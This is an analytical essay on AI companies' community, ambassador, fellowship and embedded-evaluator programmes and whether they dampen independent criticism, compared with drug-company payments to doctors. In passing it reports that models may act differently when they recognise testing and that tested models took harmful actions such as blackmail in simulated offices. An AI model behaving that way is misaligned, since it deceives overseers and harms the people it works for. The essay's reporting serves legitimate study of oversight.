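# Communities, Fellowships and Access Schemes Run by AI Companies, and Their Effect on Independent Criticism

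## The programmes AI companies run for outsiders, and what independent criticism means

AI companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, run programmes that bring them into regular contact with outsiders. Some of these programmes are clubs for experts or software developers. Others pay for research, lend computing power or let a few visitors work inside the company. Participants include academics, engineers and the staff of nonprofit testing bodies, and many of them are well placed to judge the companies in public. Medicine, where drug companies pay respected doctors to speak and advise, has long faced the question of whether closeness to a company sharpens or softens that judgement. The question is newer in research on social media.

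### Kinds of programme

Forums and ambassador programmes are sponsored communities, which are groups of outsiders that a company recruits, supports and brings together. OpenAI launched its Forum in 2023 as a meeting place for experts from many fields. Anthropic's *Claude Community Ambassadors* programme supports more than 200 people who run local events for developers.

AI companies fund outside research through fellowships, which support a person for a fixed term, and grants, which support a project. Since early 2025, Anthropic has taken on more than 200 fellows to study AI safety, the prevention of harm from AI systems. It advertised $3,850 a week for its May and July 2026 groups. Grants may come as computing time instead of cash. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lelapa AI, a South African developer, used free credits from Microsoft's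 cloud service to train and test its language model InkubaLM. Smaller awards are often API credits, which let researchers use a company's models for free through its programming interface. OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 in API credits.

A researcher-access scheme gives chosen outsiders credits, data, models or permissions that others lack, so it overlaps with free-credit schemes. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) announced free access to its most advanced models for 100,000 researchers at selected institutions. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that the offer runs through 2027 and that each researcher may invite four collaborators. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with nearly the same access as an employee. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models,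 began working this way at Anthropic in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

| Kind | Example | What the outsider receives | What the company receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | OpenAI Forum | Contact with other experts, discussions, invitations to gatherings at OpenAI's offices | Collaborators, advice, and useful applications of AI to publicise |
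| Ambassador programme | Claude Community Ambassadors | Monthly API credits, event funding, early features; no direct pay | One workshop or similar contribution a quarter, and feedback from developers |
| Fellowship | Anthropic Fellows Program | Four months' stipend, about $15,000 a month for computing, a mentor | Research on its own priorities, and possible recruits |
| Grant | Microsoft's cloud credits for Lelapa AI | Use of eight high-end processors | A developer building on its cloud |
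| Free credits | OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 of model use, valid for a year | Outside research on the safety and social effects of AI |
| Researcher-access scheme | ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Free use of advanced models through 2027 | Scientists as users, and their help in designing models |
| Embedded evaluator | METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access to internal information | An outside assessment that it can cite without publishing its secrets |

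The last column involves some inference, because companies describe what they give more fully than what they gain. Recruitment is an exception, since Anthropic reports that over 35% of past fellows later joined it full-time.

### Five conditions of independence

Independent criticism is public criticism by someone the company did not choose, cannot block and cannot easily punish. This definition breaks down into five questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

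1. Who chose the critic? A company that picks its own critics can leave out hostile ones without giving a reason.
2. Who pays? Credits and event money count here as well as stipends.
3. Who controls access? Some criticism needs only a product that anyone can buy. Other criticism needs data, unreleased models or internal documents that the company alone can open.
4. Who can block publication? Short of a veto, a company may hold a redaction right, which is a contractual power to remove information from an outsider's report before it appears.
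5. Who can end the relationship? A critic who could lose credits or a desk next month has a reason to hold back this month, however generous the present terms.

Very few critics of AI companies are independent in every respect. An academic who buys an ordinary subscription and writes a hostile paper wasn't chosen by the company, pays her own way and needs no one's permission to publish. But the company still runs the model she is studying and can close her account. OpenAI holds even the researchers it subsidises to its usage policies, and tells safety researchers who think it suspended them by mistake to appeal through its help centre.

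METR's work at Anthropic is a more mixed case. METR has its own money, and reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But Anthropic selected METR, and it grants access and can withdraw it. METR had only partial control over what was published. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions.

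Masakhane, an African research community, designed Uhura, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for African languages, and used it to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The testers therefore set their own task, but OpenAI supplied free credits and several co-authors had ties to a model provider. The team could also examine only the behaviour that the companies exposed through their commercial interfaces. Adan and colleagues rate Uhura's independence as partial. They give a high rating to Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group that tested speech recognition on computing time funded by a Hewlett Foundation grant.

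Adan and colleagues compared twelve African projects, separating authority over a test's design from authority over the computing, data, funding and model access needed to run it. Teams with authority only over design were rated no higher than partially independent, and the two projects with a high rating had both kinds of authority. The researchers warn that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Twelve cases are also too few for a statistical claim. The comparison does show that a team can have full intellectual control of its work and still rely on a company's goodwill to carry it out.

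### Co-optation

The American sociologist Philip Selznick gave the best-known account of how an organisation can absorb its potential opponents, a process he called co-optation. His book *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) examined the Tennessee Valley Authority, an agency the US government set up in 1933 to develop a poor river basin in the South. Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, quotes his definition of co-optation, in which an organisation absorbs new elements into its leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence".

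The Authority described its policy as democracy at the grass roots. Selznick found that in practice it adapted less to the valley's people than to established local institutions with the power to help or obstruct it. It gave potential opponents a part in its decisions and made concessions to them. In his account, an organisation uses formal co-optation when it needs to look legitimate or reach the relevant public, and informal co-optation when particular centres of power put pressure on it and it must accommodate them to survive. If a company's expert forum co-opts anyone, it would seem to fit the formal kind.

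When people use "co-optation" as an accusation, it is easy to forget that the organisation also makes concessions, as the agency did in Selznick's case. A critic whom a company draws in may gain real influence over its decisions, and may at the same time become somewhat less willing to attack it in public.

Co-optation can happen without bribery, which buys a particular act from someone who knows what the money is for, or censorship, which stops a person from publishing something they still want to publish. For example, a researcher might join a company's forum, get to know the staff, hear the reasons behind an unpopular decision, and then take her next complaint to an employee by private message instead of writing an article. The company may even fix the fault sooner, but the public never learns that there was one. Selznick's definition includes a purpose, but criticism can soften in the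 same way without anyone planning it, so a company's good intentions do not rule it out.

### Two hypotheses about access

The case for these programmes is that they let outsiders see things they otherwise could not. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, makes this case strongly in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside testers often received only the final model, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using it internally for a long time, and some of the worst dangers could arise during that use. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. For example, they depend on whether its monitoring covers every use and what staff do when they notice something wrong. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave accordingly.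 Anthropic adds that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or has commercial value, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions.

Apollo has an interest in this argument, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named it as one of four embedded assessors, alongside METR, Goodfire and Transluce. The argument is still sound, because nobody can inspect a monitoring system from outside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which addresses part of the worry about such arrangements.

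The rival hypothesis is that selection, gratitude and dependence make criticism rarer or milder, and that this can happen even when everyone is honest. Selection operates before a programme begins. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can choose scientists from a varied field whose outlook already suits it and fund them without interfering in their work, so no one's opinion has to change. Gratitude comes later, once a person has received help and made friends. Dependence matters when a researcher will need the company's systems again next year, and so has a reason to avoid findings that might put that access at risk.

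Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, applies this reasoning to the most independent-looking kind of programme and answers the title's question with a flat no. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises this candour but argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The ties create a conflict of interest, meaning that they could sway METR's judgement, but this evidence does not show that they have done so.

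Both hypotheses can be true of the same person, since a member may learn more but also say less. The dispute is over which effect is larger, and the two hypotheses lead to different expectations about what members publish.

If the main effect of these programmes is to give members access, members should publish more criticism than similar outsiders, because they can find more problems. If the main effect is to make members dependent on the company, each should publish less criticism after joining than before. But simply counting published criticism is a poor test, because a company that funds hundreds of new researchers could raise the total even if each of them held back, and an insider who gets a fault fixed before release may have nothing left to write about.

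The severity of the reported faults is more informative. If access helps critics, they should report more serious faults than outsiders can find, whereas if dependence restrains them, they should report small or already repaired ones, in gentle language. Redaction makes these effects harder to tell apart, because the most serious findings may also contain the most confidential detail. Removing that detail can make a report mild even if its author's judgement never softened.

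The subject matter of criticism may be the most revealing sign of a programme's effect. Real access should turn criticism towards things outsiders cannot see, such as training, internal use and the handling of warnings, while dependence should shift it towards topics the company proposes and away from the company's own choices. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see such a shift in research on social media, where Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or facilitated studies of labels that deter users from sharing bad content. The studies may be useful, but they direct attention to users' behaviour and away from the product's design.

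AI companies propose topics too. The list for OpenAI's research credits includes fairness, misuse and the inner workings of models, but not the company's own conduct, although applicants may suggest other subjects. At Anthropic, mentors pitch projects to the fellows. Anthropic's list of the fellows' work still includes a test of 16 leading models in simulated offices, in which models from several companies took harmful actions, including blackmail. This is evidence against the crude version of the dependence hypothesis, which holds that sponsored researchers produce only good news. It is weaker evidence against the subtler version, because dangerous behaviour by models was already on Anthropic's agenda and the results reflected badly on the whole industry.

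### The missing comparison

Nobody can settle whether these programmes affect members' criticism, because nobody can observe what members would have said had they never joined. People who stayed outside are a poor comparison because companies choose whom to admit.

The published record alone cannot show whether a programme increased or reduced its members' criticism, because members may have differed from non-members before they joined. Suppose that 10 of 100 members publish serious criticism in a year, compared with 20 of 100 non-members. The programme appears to have halved criticism. But if the company admitted people who already liked it, and only 5 of them would have published criticism without the programme, then the programme doubled that number. The gap of minus 10 combines an effect of plus 5 with a prior difference of minus 15. If the company instead admitted habitual critics, and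 30 of them would have published criticism without the programme, then the programme reduced that number by two-thirds. The same gap then combines an effect of minus 20 with a prior difference of plus 10.

A company with more qualified applicants than places could remove much of the selection problem by drawing names at random. The statements of those who lost the draw would then show roughly what the winners would have said without a place. Comparing people who were barely admitted with people who just missed out would be a weaker alternative, and would require the company's own records of its decisions. Neither method would detect selection across a whole field. When funded scientists publish more and rise to senior posts, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect, their questions and methods spread to researchers who never took the company's money, so the comparison group changes too.

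## Forums and ambassador programmes: what members get and what they give

Selection is easier to see in forums and ambassador programmes than elsewhere, because the companies advertise for members and describe the sort of person they want. They also describe the work members will do, which can serve as promotion of a product, feedback to the company on what works and what doesn't, or scrutiny of the product or the company on behalf of people outside it. Scrutiny needs an outlet that the company does not control. An ambassador who discovers that a coding tool deletes files is giving feedback when she writes to the company's engineers, and scrutinising the tool when she warns other users in public.

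### The OpenAI Forum

OpenAI started the Forum in 2023 and announced it publicly in February 2024. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that anyone could apply but that OpenAI would screen applicants, and concluded that the Forum "basically seems like an OpenAI fan club". A user on OpenAI's message board for developers thought it looked more like a focus group, and the Forum turned out to fit both descriptions.

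Applicants needed expertise in a profession or academic field, an interest in how AI affected it, and one hour to spare each quarter. In return they could attend technical talks, roundtables and dinners at OpenAI, and meet its researchers. OpenAI promised that members would help create the programme of events, and offered paid work to those who wanted it.

OpenAI (2024) recorded an evening event for the paid experts it calls AI trainers. Natalie Cone, who leads the OpenAI Forum, explained that they label data and evaluate models, and that some write new questions in their own field that GPT-4 is expected to get wrong. OpenAI chooses trainers through screening questions and trial assessments. It invites anyone who successfully completes one stage of a project to join the Forum, so some Forum members have also been its paid contractors.

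Some of this work concerns serious dangers. In one test, OpenAI gave biology students and postdoctoral researchers a problem related to catastrophic biological risk. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use ChatGPT. The difference between their results is an estimate of how much the model adds to what people could find out without it. Other members, with a background in computer security, helped build practice systems for the models to break into. Each system contained a hidden piece of information, and retrieving it showed that the model's attack had worked.

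OpenAI said it could not have built these tests of models without outside experts, but it chose the questions, ran the tests and decided what to do about the answers. Spencer Papay, who managed the trainers' projects, defined good work as "alignment to research objectives", meaning those of OpenAI's research teams. An expert who thought OpenAI was testing for the wrong danger could raise this as feedback at the researchers' office hours.

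OpenAI now lets anyone with an email address register as a guest of the Forum and watch talks, but full members need proven expertise and an invitation from a member or an employee. OpenAI does not allow anonymous profiles, which it says would bring spam and less meaningful discussion, and it usually checks identities through LinkedIn. A member who complains on the Forum therefore does so under her own name, in front of the company's staff. The current membership criteria no longer mention an hour a quarter, although an undated OpenAI page for universities still does. That page also lists a team that customers of ChatGPT Edu, the version sold to universities, can email if OpenAI has not accepted them within two working days.

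OpenAI does not publish a membership figure for the Forum. Its page for universities mentions a "community of 10,000+ education leaders", who may or may not be Forum members. *Complete and Ongoing History of the OpenAI Developer Community* mentions a million people, but they belong to the separate message board for developers.

The Forum's public events are mostly about using AI. *Forum Hits of 2025* (2026), OpenAI's own selection, includes a professor's use of AI in the classroom, a basketball team's use of it to engage fans, and advice on careers at OpenAI. Cone announced in a newsletter that OpenAI's recruiting team was returning "by incredibly popular demand". In November 2026 OpenAI posted a session in which three owners of one-person businesses showed how they use ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool.

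Other events deal with risk. At a talk in March 2024, OpenAI explained its red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and invited the audience to join its cybersecurity work. *What We Learned at the OpenAI Forum* (Pruet, 2026) describes a June 2024 meeting of leaders from philanthropy, national security, universities and healthcare. Its stated purpose was to plan a common approach to using advanced AI.

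Critics do appear at the Forum, but there is no reliable count of how many speakers have criticised OpenAI. Any count would depend on who qualifies as a critic, and recordings would miss what members say at private dinners. OpenAI lists a panel on responsible AI for teenagers that included Chris Lehane, who has run its global affairs, and Kate Ruane, who has worked on free expression at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. In March 2026 OpenAI posted a conversation between its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and the mathematician Terence Tao. Six months later Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that AI companies' race to solve famous problems was harming the subject. Appearing at the Forum plainly did not silence Tao, but he is one of the most secure academics alive, so his case is weak evidence of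 how it would affect a junior researcher who hopes for paid evaluation work.

OpenAI seems to have built the Forum to get feedback and find experts to hire, and much of the public programme is promotion. Members do real scrutiny, but it is mostly limited to models, and OpenAI commissions it.

### Claude Community Ambassadors

Anthropic's programme for developers recruits people who already have a local following. Applicants describe the community they lead, what they have built with Claude and the first event they would run. Anthropic speaks briefly with the strongest candidates. Those it accepts sign an Ambassador Agreement, join a private online space with its staff, and receive credits and a kit of ready-made event materials. By mid-2026 the programme had produced at least 290 meetups in 107 cities and 37 countries, with at least 40,000 attendees in total, about 140 per meetup.

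Anthropic says it wants "honest voices", meaning people who are excited about Claude and "say so", and who also "tell us when something doesn't work". The ideal member it describes is enthusiastic in public and takes objections to Anthropic, though nothing in the description forbids an ambassador from complaining publicly.

The feedback may still be valuable. Ambassadors also take part in a Builders Council, and a fault one of them finds in an unreleased feature may never reach ordinary users. But early access can also serve as publicity, which was part of the complaint when some of the artists testing Sora protested in 2024.

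Members can stay as long as they are meeting the quarterly commitment and "staying engaged", and they may leave and reapply later. Ambassadors' main role is to teach people to build with Claude, so the programme is mainly for promotion and secondarily for feedback. Anthropic does not ask ambassadors to investigate anything.

### Students who represent Claude

Anthropic picked its first student ambassadors in April 2025, according to The Pitt News, the student newspaper at the University of Pittsburgh. That autumn it recruited through a marketing agency, Wasserman Next Gen. The agency's *Claude Student Ambassador* offered students $1,750 for ten weeks at ten hours a week, or $17.50 an hour before tax. They would start a club for people building with AI, run events, report on all their activity and become "the face of Claude" to departments and student groups. Anthropic's *Join a Claude Campus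 Program* also asked some of them to "create content to spread the word about why you love Claude".

The terms for 2026–27 are more generous, and the language is less enthusiastic. Anthropic's *Supporting student builders* lists a stipend of $3,600. The programme lasts from September to June, and an outside agency still helps to run it. There is now a separate track for each level of study. Undergraduates lead Claude Builder Clubs, with workshops and hackathons (short competitions to build software). Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers teach colleagues to use Claude in science. Master's students host discussion groups on "the big questions in AI and society". These groups are the part of the programme most likely to touch on Anthropic itself.

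Shreyash Ranjan, one of the first two ambassadors at Pittsburgh, told The Pitt News that Anthropic's mission was "just to promote the use of Claude". Amir Valizadeh, a first-year member of the club there, said early meetings were largely about why Claude was so good, and later ones gave members more time to test it and experiment. Ranjan said the club struggled to attract students from outside computer science.

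Clubs offer practical benefits to those who attend. Columbia Business School advertised a free Claude Pro subscription and API credits for people who attended its club's opening meeting. The State Press (2025), the student paper at Arizona State University, described a club that had been founded that semester, worked closely with Anthropic and wanted to bring its members job opportunities.

A club's name does not always show who supports it. The student jc2409 (2025) announced in *Launching the Cambridge University AI Build Club* that he had founded the club as part of his role as an Anthropic ambassador. He was open about the connection, but someone who saw only the club's name on a poster could take it for an ordinary student society.

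Anthropic's community programmes make room for worries about AI. Greg Feingold, who oversees them, told Marketing Brew (*On campuses, GenAI companies brand themselves as academic friends, not foes*, 2025) that exploring problems and possible solutions was "a big part of our programming". He cited a roundtable at the London School of Economics where staff and students discussed their concerns about AI in education. Those concerns were about how AI is used in universities, though, and a student could discuss cheating, for example, without discussing how Anthropic trains or sells its models.

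### Similar schemes at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI runs two schemes. Its Student Collective appoints undergraduates as Campus Leads, and OpenAI lists loving its tools as the first qualification. Its Codex Ambassadors scheme is for established developers, who organise events or publish tutorials and comments about Codex. Google recruits students in the United States as advocates for its AI products, and their main focus is "driving awareness and usage".

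| Programme | Time | Pay | Ties to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Community Ambassadors | One activity a quarter, with no fixed end | None, but credits and event money | May not be an ambassador for a direct competitor |
| Claude campus ambassadors | September 2026 to June 2027; weekly hours not published | $3,600 | No public rule |
| OpenAI Campus Leads | 4–6 hours a week, August 2026 to June 2027 | Cash each semester, amount not published | No formal role representing another AI company |
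| Codex Ambassadors | One contribution a month for six months, renewable | None, but a subscription and credits | Must list other programmes when applying |
| Google Student Ambassadors | Up to 15 hours a week, until December 2026 | Paid, amount not published | No conflicting employment with other AI platforms |

The limits on ties to rivals are normal for people who represent a brand, and they don't stop anyone from using a competitor's product. They would make little sense if the role were to scrutinise AI companies, because someone who knew several of them from the inside would be especially useful. OpenAI's list of qualifications for Campus Leads rules out current interns at other AI companies, but its application form allows internships.

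Codex Ambassadors come closest to publishing assessments of a product. OpenAI counts a "thoughtful take on a product release" towards the monthly contribution, and a critical review could presumably qualify. But ambassadors must follow programme guidance, and OpenAI says it wants people who love Codex.

All these companies collect feedback as well. Arab News' *Google launches first Gemini Student Ambassador program in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that students there pass comments directly to Google's product teams in return for mentoring and training. Google had already run versions in Indonesia, South Korea and India. When OpenAI advertised for someone to manage its campus leaders, it preferred candidates who had experience of turning community insights into recommendations for "product, education, or marketing teams". Students' comments might therefore influence marketing as well as products.

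### Terms that outsiders cannot read

The public descriptions leave out most of what would matter to a member who wanted to criticise the company. Anthropic does not appear to publish its Ambassador Agreement, and it makes the campus stipend "subject to program terms" without publishing those either. A duty to keep unreleased features secret would be unsurprising, but outsiders cannot tell how long any such duty lasts, whether it covers conversations in the private space, or whether Anthropic can use an ambassador's name and image in its publicity. Anthropic lets ambassadors list the role on their CVs and online profiles.

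The rules for ending membership are just as unclear. "Staying engaged" could mean only answering messages, or it could give Anthropic a reason to drop an ambassador whose talks had turned hostile. No public definition rules out the second reading.

OpenAI's *Events code of conduct* (2022) requires courtesy and forbids harassment at all the company's events. OpenAI's *Codex Ambassador application form* asks applicants to accept the programme's values and code of conduct. The Forum seems to have no public membership agreement, so its rules on confidentiality and expulsion, if any, are unknown.

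Companies can publish their ambassador terms, as the software company Superhuman (2026) has done online, promising to keep them short and plain. It offers members early access and asks them to be honest with it, "including telling us what isn't working". Like Anthropic, it asks members to report problems to the company.

### Whether this is only marketing

One could reasonably argue that none of this has much to do with criticism. Companies have paid students to represent them for years. The journalist Kaya Yurieff describes students once carrying Red Bull backpacks to class, and the cosmetics company Clinique now paying them to post about its products and hand out samples. People don't see this as an attempt to suppress research on cosmetics. Those who apply to represent Claude or ChatGPT mostly like the product already, so the programmes have few objections to soften. The perks are modest,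 although research on gifts to doctors gives some reason not to dismiss them just because they are small.

Students' opinions of AI also suggest that the ambassadors have not won them over. Fortune (2026) reported open disgust with the AI boom among that year's graduates, some of whom booed speakers at their ceremonies, even though 57% of American college students used AI in their coursework every week. The workshops also meet a need. Duke University usually considers 20 to 30 people a good turnout for a technology workshop, but four sessions on AI in the summer of 2025 drew between 700 and 800 students, one of its IT directors told Marketing Brew. A student who learns to use Claude from an ambassador loses nothing and may become better at seeing its faults.

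This argument is mostly right about the clubs and developer meetups. An ambassador who teaches programmers to use Codex is doing what a sales representative does, and few people would have expected her to investigate OpenAI.

Informed criticism comes from a small group of people who understand the technology, have time to examine it and can find an audience. Several of these programmes recruit those people. An OpenAI Campus Lead gives 160 to 240 hours over 40 weeks to workshops, study sessions and showcases. A technically able student might otherwise have spent some of that time testing models independently or running an AI society with no sponsor. Such a society could still meet, but it would have to compete with a club that gives away subscriptions worth $20 a month and can introduce its members to Anthropic's staff.

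This worry is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured it. On many campuses, the alternative to a Claude Builder Club may have been no club. Companies also haven't taken over every campus venue, since a student newspaper published Ranjan's blunt account of his job.

The reply is stronger where a programme reaches people whose work includes judging companies. The Forum seeks out academics and policy experts, and it has also brought in journalists. OpenAI's *AI at Work in Local News* advertised an event in Los Angeles with senior figures from three Californian news organisations, including the head of CalMatters, which covers state politics and policy. OpenAI said editorial independence should stay with human journalists. Going to a workshop does not compromise a newsroom, but people who may have to report on OpenAI were learning about AI at an event OpenAI had organised.

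Anthropic's discussion groups for master's students raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The influence of AI companies is one of the big questions about AI and society, and a student paid by one of them will choose the topics and chair the discussion. She may do it fairly, and Anthropic may welcome harsh criticism in a session. The company has not said publicly whether a host could invite one of its critics to speak without asking first.

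## Paid opinion leaders in medicine: what small payments do

The evidence on how small benefits affect the people who receive them is far better in medicine than in AI. Since August 2013, US law has required drug companies to record their gifts and fees to doctors, and a public database called Open Payments lists them. Researchers can match each payment to the doctor's prescriptions under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans. Most of the payments are meals. Companies pay much larger sums to key opinion leaders, respected doctors who speak, advise or teach for them and whose colleagues listen to them.

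### How companies find and manage opinion leaders

The idea of the opinion leader comes from sociology. Paul Lazarsfeld, who studied how Americans decided their votes in 1940, used the term for people with unusual influence on those around them. In the 1950s the drug company Pfizer funded his student Elihu Katz and others to study how doctors took up the antibiotic tetracycline. The researchers advised Pfizer to make systematic use of opinion leaders, and Pfizer paid them to keep the results out of medical journals to get a head start on its competitors. Sergio Sismondo, who researches drug companies' influence on medical knowledge, tells this story in *Possession*, a chapter of *Ghost-Managed Medicine* (2018).

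The study may have been wrong. When Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien reanalysed the data and accounted for a rival company's advertising, the apparent influence of colleagues disappeared. Sismondo argues that the industry then made the theory true by acting on it, giving ordinary doctors the training, platform and audience that made them influential.

Sismondo draws on industry conferences, marketing material and interviews with 14 doctors who had each received more than $100,000 from drug companies in a single year. One of the two kinds of opinion leader he describes is the local speaker, who usually starts with a nomination from a sales representative. In 2001 a representative of the drug company Wyeth offered the psychiatrist Daniel Carlat $500 for each one-hour lunchtime talk about an antidepressant, or $750 if he had to drive an hour, plus a paid training trip to New York. Training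 usually lasts two or three days. The company then supplies scripted answers to common questions and slides that speakers may not change. Kimberly Elliott, a former sales representative, said her company compared prescriptions before and after a talk and did not invite back speakers who had made too little difference.

These programmes can be very large. *Promoting opioids, a story about how to influence medical science and opinions* describes a contract under which the drug company Mallinckrodt paid an agency $677,110 for 175 talks about one opioid in the last three months of 2011, or almost $3,900 a talk.

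Companies take more care over well-known researchers. Specialist firms rank them by citations and place in professional networks, and plan how to approach them. These researchers may receive seats on advisory boards, support for their research, $2,500 or more for a talk, and sometimes authorship of papers that the company's team has largely prepared. Getting advice is often a minor purpose of the boards. One consultant told a conference about a company that filed the minutes of a meeting, forgot them, and held the same meeting again every quarter.

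A senior researcher whom Sismondo calls Dr Kessel once saw the "individual management plan" a company kept on him. It listed planned meetings and the expected result of each. He told an audience of drug company managers that he disliked being managed. They suggested other words for it, such as "engagement", but none suggested changing the practice. Such plans also include critics. One marketing firm recommended involving as many experts as possible, even where the aim was "to neutralize a non-advocate".

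Drug companies want opinion leaders to be sincere. A consultant told one conference that credibility was an opinion leader's most important asset and that an obvious salesman would soon lose it. A doctor who uses a drug she promotes also gives her colleagues an example to copy. Merck found that meetings led by opinion leaders returned almost twice as much on its investment as those led by sales representatives. Nearly all of Sismondo's interviewees insisted that they believed in the products they promoted, and one said his parents took many of them.

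Speakers can be sincere while the company still has a great deal of control. It can look for doctors who already like the drug, give them accurate but favourable evidence, and pay for the room. Even if nobody lies, colleagues hear much more from doctors who admire the drug than from those who doubt it. The company may also be trying to influence the speaker. Shahram Ahari, another former sales representative, wrote that companies expected speakers to show their appreciation by prescribing more. In an extreme case, the US Department of Justice accused Insys Therapeutics, which sold a fentanyl product, of using speaking fees as illegal kickbacks for prescriptions.

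### What happens to prescribing

In *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (2016), DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues compared doctors who had accepted a meal with doctors who had not. The study covered 279,669 doctors and four branded drugs. The average meal cost less than $20, but accepting a single meal was associated with higher odds of prescribing the promoted drug over alternatives in its class. The odds were 18% higher for a cholesterol drug, 52% and 70% higher for two blood-pressure drugs, and 118% higher for an antidepressant.

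Those percentages are relative, so the absolute changes are smaller than they sound. The antidepressant made up 0.6% of prescriptions in its class, and raising the odds by 118% from that level would take it to about 1.3%. The direction of cause is also unclear. The researchers counted meals from August to December 2013 but prescriptions from the whole year, so some of the prescriptions came before the meal. DeJong and colleagues say they found an association, not a cause.

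Many other researchers have found the same pattern. *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* (Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues, November 2020) reviewed 36 studies. According to I.M. Matters' *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (2020), these contained 101 analyses, of which 89 linked payments to more prescribing. No study found only null results, and 25 studies tested for a stronger association with more or larger payments and found one. The reviewers concluded that payments probably change prescribing, but they judged 21 of the 36 studies to be at serious risk of bias and warned that researchers may have left null results unpublished.

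The most important bias comes from how companies choose doctors. Sales teams track prescriptions and visit the doctors who already prescribe most, so paid doctors would prescribe more of the drug even if the lunches had no effect. A stronger association with larger payments does not rule this out, because companies have reason to spend most on their best customers. *Nothing for Something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2024) notes that more than half of the 36 studies did not account for this targeting.

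One remedy is to follow the same doctors over time. Suppose a company buys lunch for a doctor who writes 109 prescriptions a month for its drug, but not for one who writes 100. A few months later they write 115 and 102. The gap is now 13, but the first doctor's prescriptions rose by 6 and the second doctor's rose by 2 without any lunch, so a better estimate of the effect is 4. This assumes that both would have followed the same trend if neither had been paid. Researchers check the assumption by comparing the prescribing trends of paid and unpaid doctors before the payments began.

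Carey, Lieber and Miller (2020), in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, applied this method to 574 drugs and almost half a million doctors. Doctors who later received a payment were already prescribing 9% more of the drug by value, but their prescribing was not growing faster than other doctors'. It began to rise in the month of the first payment. Over the following year, spending on the drug was 7.6% higher and the number of patients taking it was 1.8% higher, and then the effect faded. Payments of $20 or less raised monthly spending by about $11 in the first six months, compared with $12 for payments of all sizes. Carey, Daly and Li found a 4% rise in spending on cancer drugs in the year after a first payment, and 97% of the payments in their data were for meals.

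The difference between the two methods is easiest to see when both are applied to the same patients. In *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues (2023) studied four uses of cancer drugs that guidelines advise against or that cost more without working better. They first compared patients of oncologists who received industry payments with patients of those who didn't, then compared each oncologist's patients in periods with and without payments.

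| Use of the drug | Paid against unpaid oncologists | Same oncologist, paid against unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Denosumab, for a type of prostate cancer where guidelines advise against it | +17.5 points | +7.4 points |
| White-blood-cell boosters, with chemotherapy that rarely requires them | +5.8 points | +0.4 points, could be zero |
| Nab-paclitaxel, in place of a cheaper drug that works as well | +7.6 points | +1.7 points |
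| Branded drugs, where a cheaper equivalent exists | −4.6 points | +1.2 points, could be zero |

In the second comparison, the gap shrank by more than half for denosumab and by more than three-quarters for nab-paclitaxel. Much of the apparent effect of payments was a lasting difference between doctors who received them and those who did not, but some effect remained for both drugs.

Following the same doctors doesn't rule out every other explanation. For example, a representative might call just as a doctor joins a busier clinic. Agha and Zeltzer (2019), in *Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks*, faced a similar problem when they studied three new blood thinners. Doctors who later received payments were already increasing their use of the drugs, so the researchers had to subtract that earlier trend, and their results depend on having done so correctly. They estimate that prescribing rose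 6% after a speaking or consulting payment and 5% after a meal. Together, these studies make it very likely that payments, or the sales visits that come with them, change what doctors prescribe, typically by a few per cent.

### Why a lunch might matter

Selection explains part of the correlation, but it does not easily explain why prescribing rises in the same month as a lunch. Reciprocity might, since people often feel they should return even a small favour. Doctors might also become familiar with a drug and prescribe it more readily, the visits might act as repeated advertising, or doctors might learn something useful from them.

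Agha and Zeltzer have the best evidence that reciprocity cannot be the whole explanation. When a company paid a doctor to speak or consult, colleagues who shared patients with that doctor prescribed about 2% more of the drug, although they had received nothing from that payment. The effect was more than three times as large among colleagues who shared many patients with the paid doctor as among those who shared few. A family doctor who keeps seeing patients return from a specialist with the same new drug may come to think of it as the normal choice. Paid doctors shared patients with more than 60 colleagues on average, so a payment's total effect on colleagues was larger than its effect on the doctor who received it.

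Carey, Lieber and Miller also found little sign that paid doctors were loyal to the company. Five major drugs lost their patents during the period they studied, and doctors who had received payments switched patients to cheap generics just as quickly as other doctors. Pharmacists can often make that switch themselves, which weakens the test, but a doctor who felt strongly indebted could have insisted on the brand.

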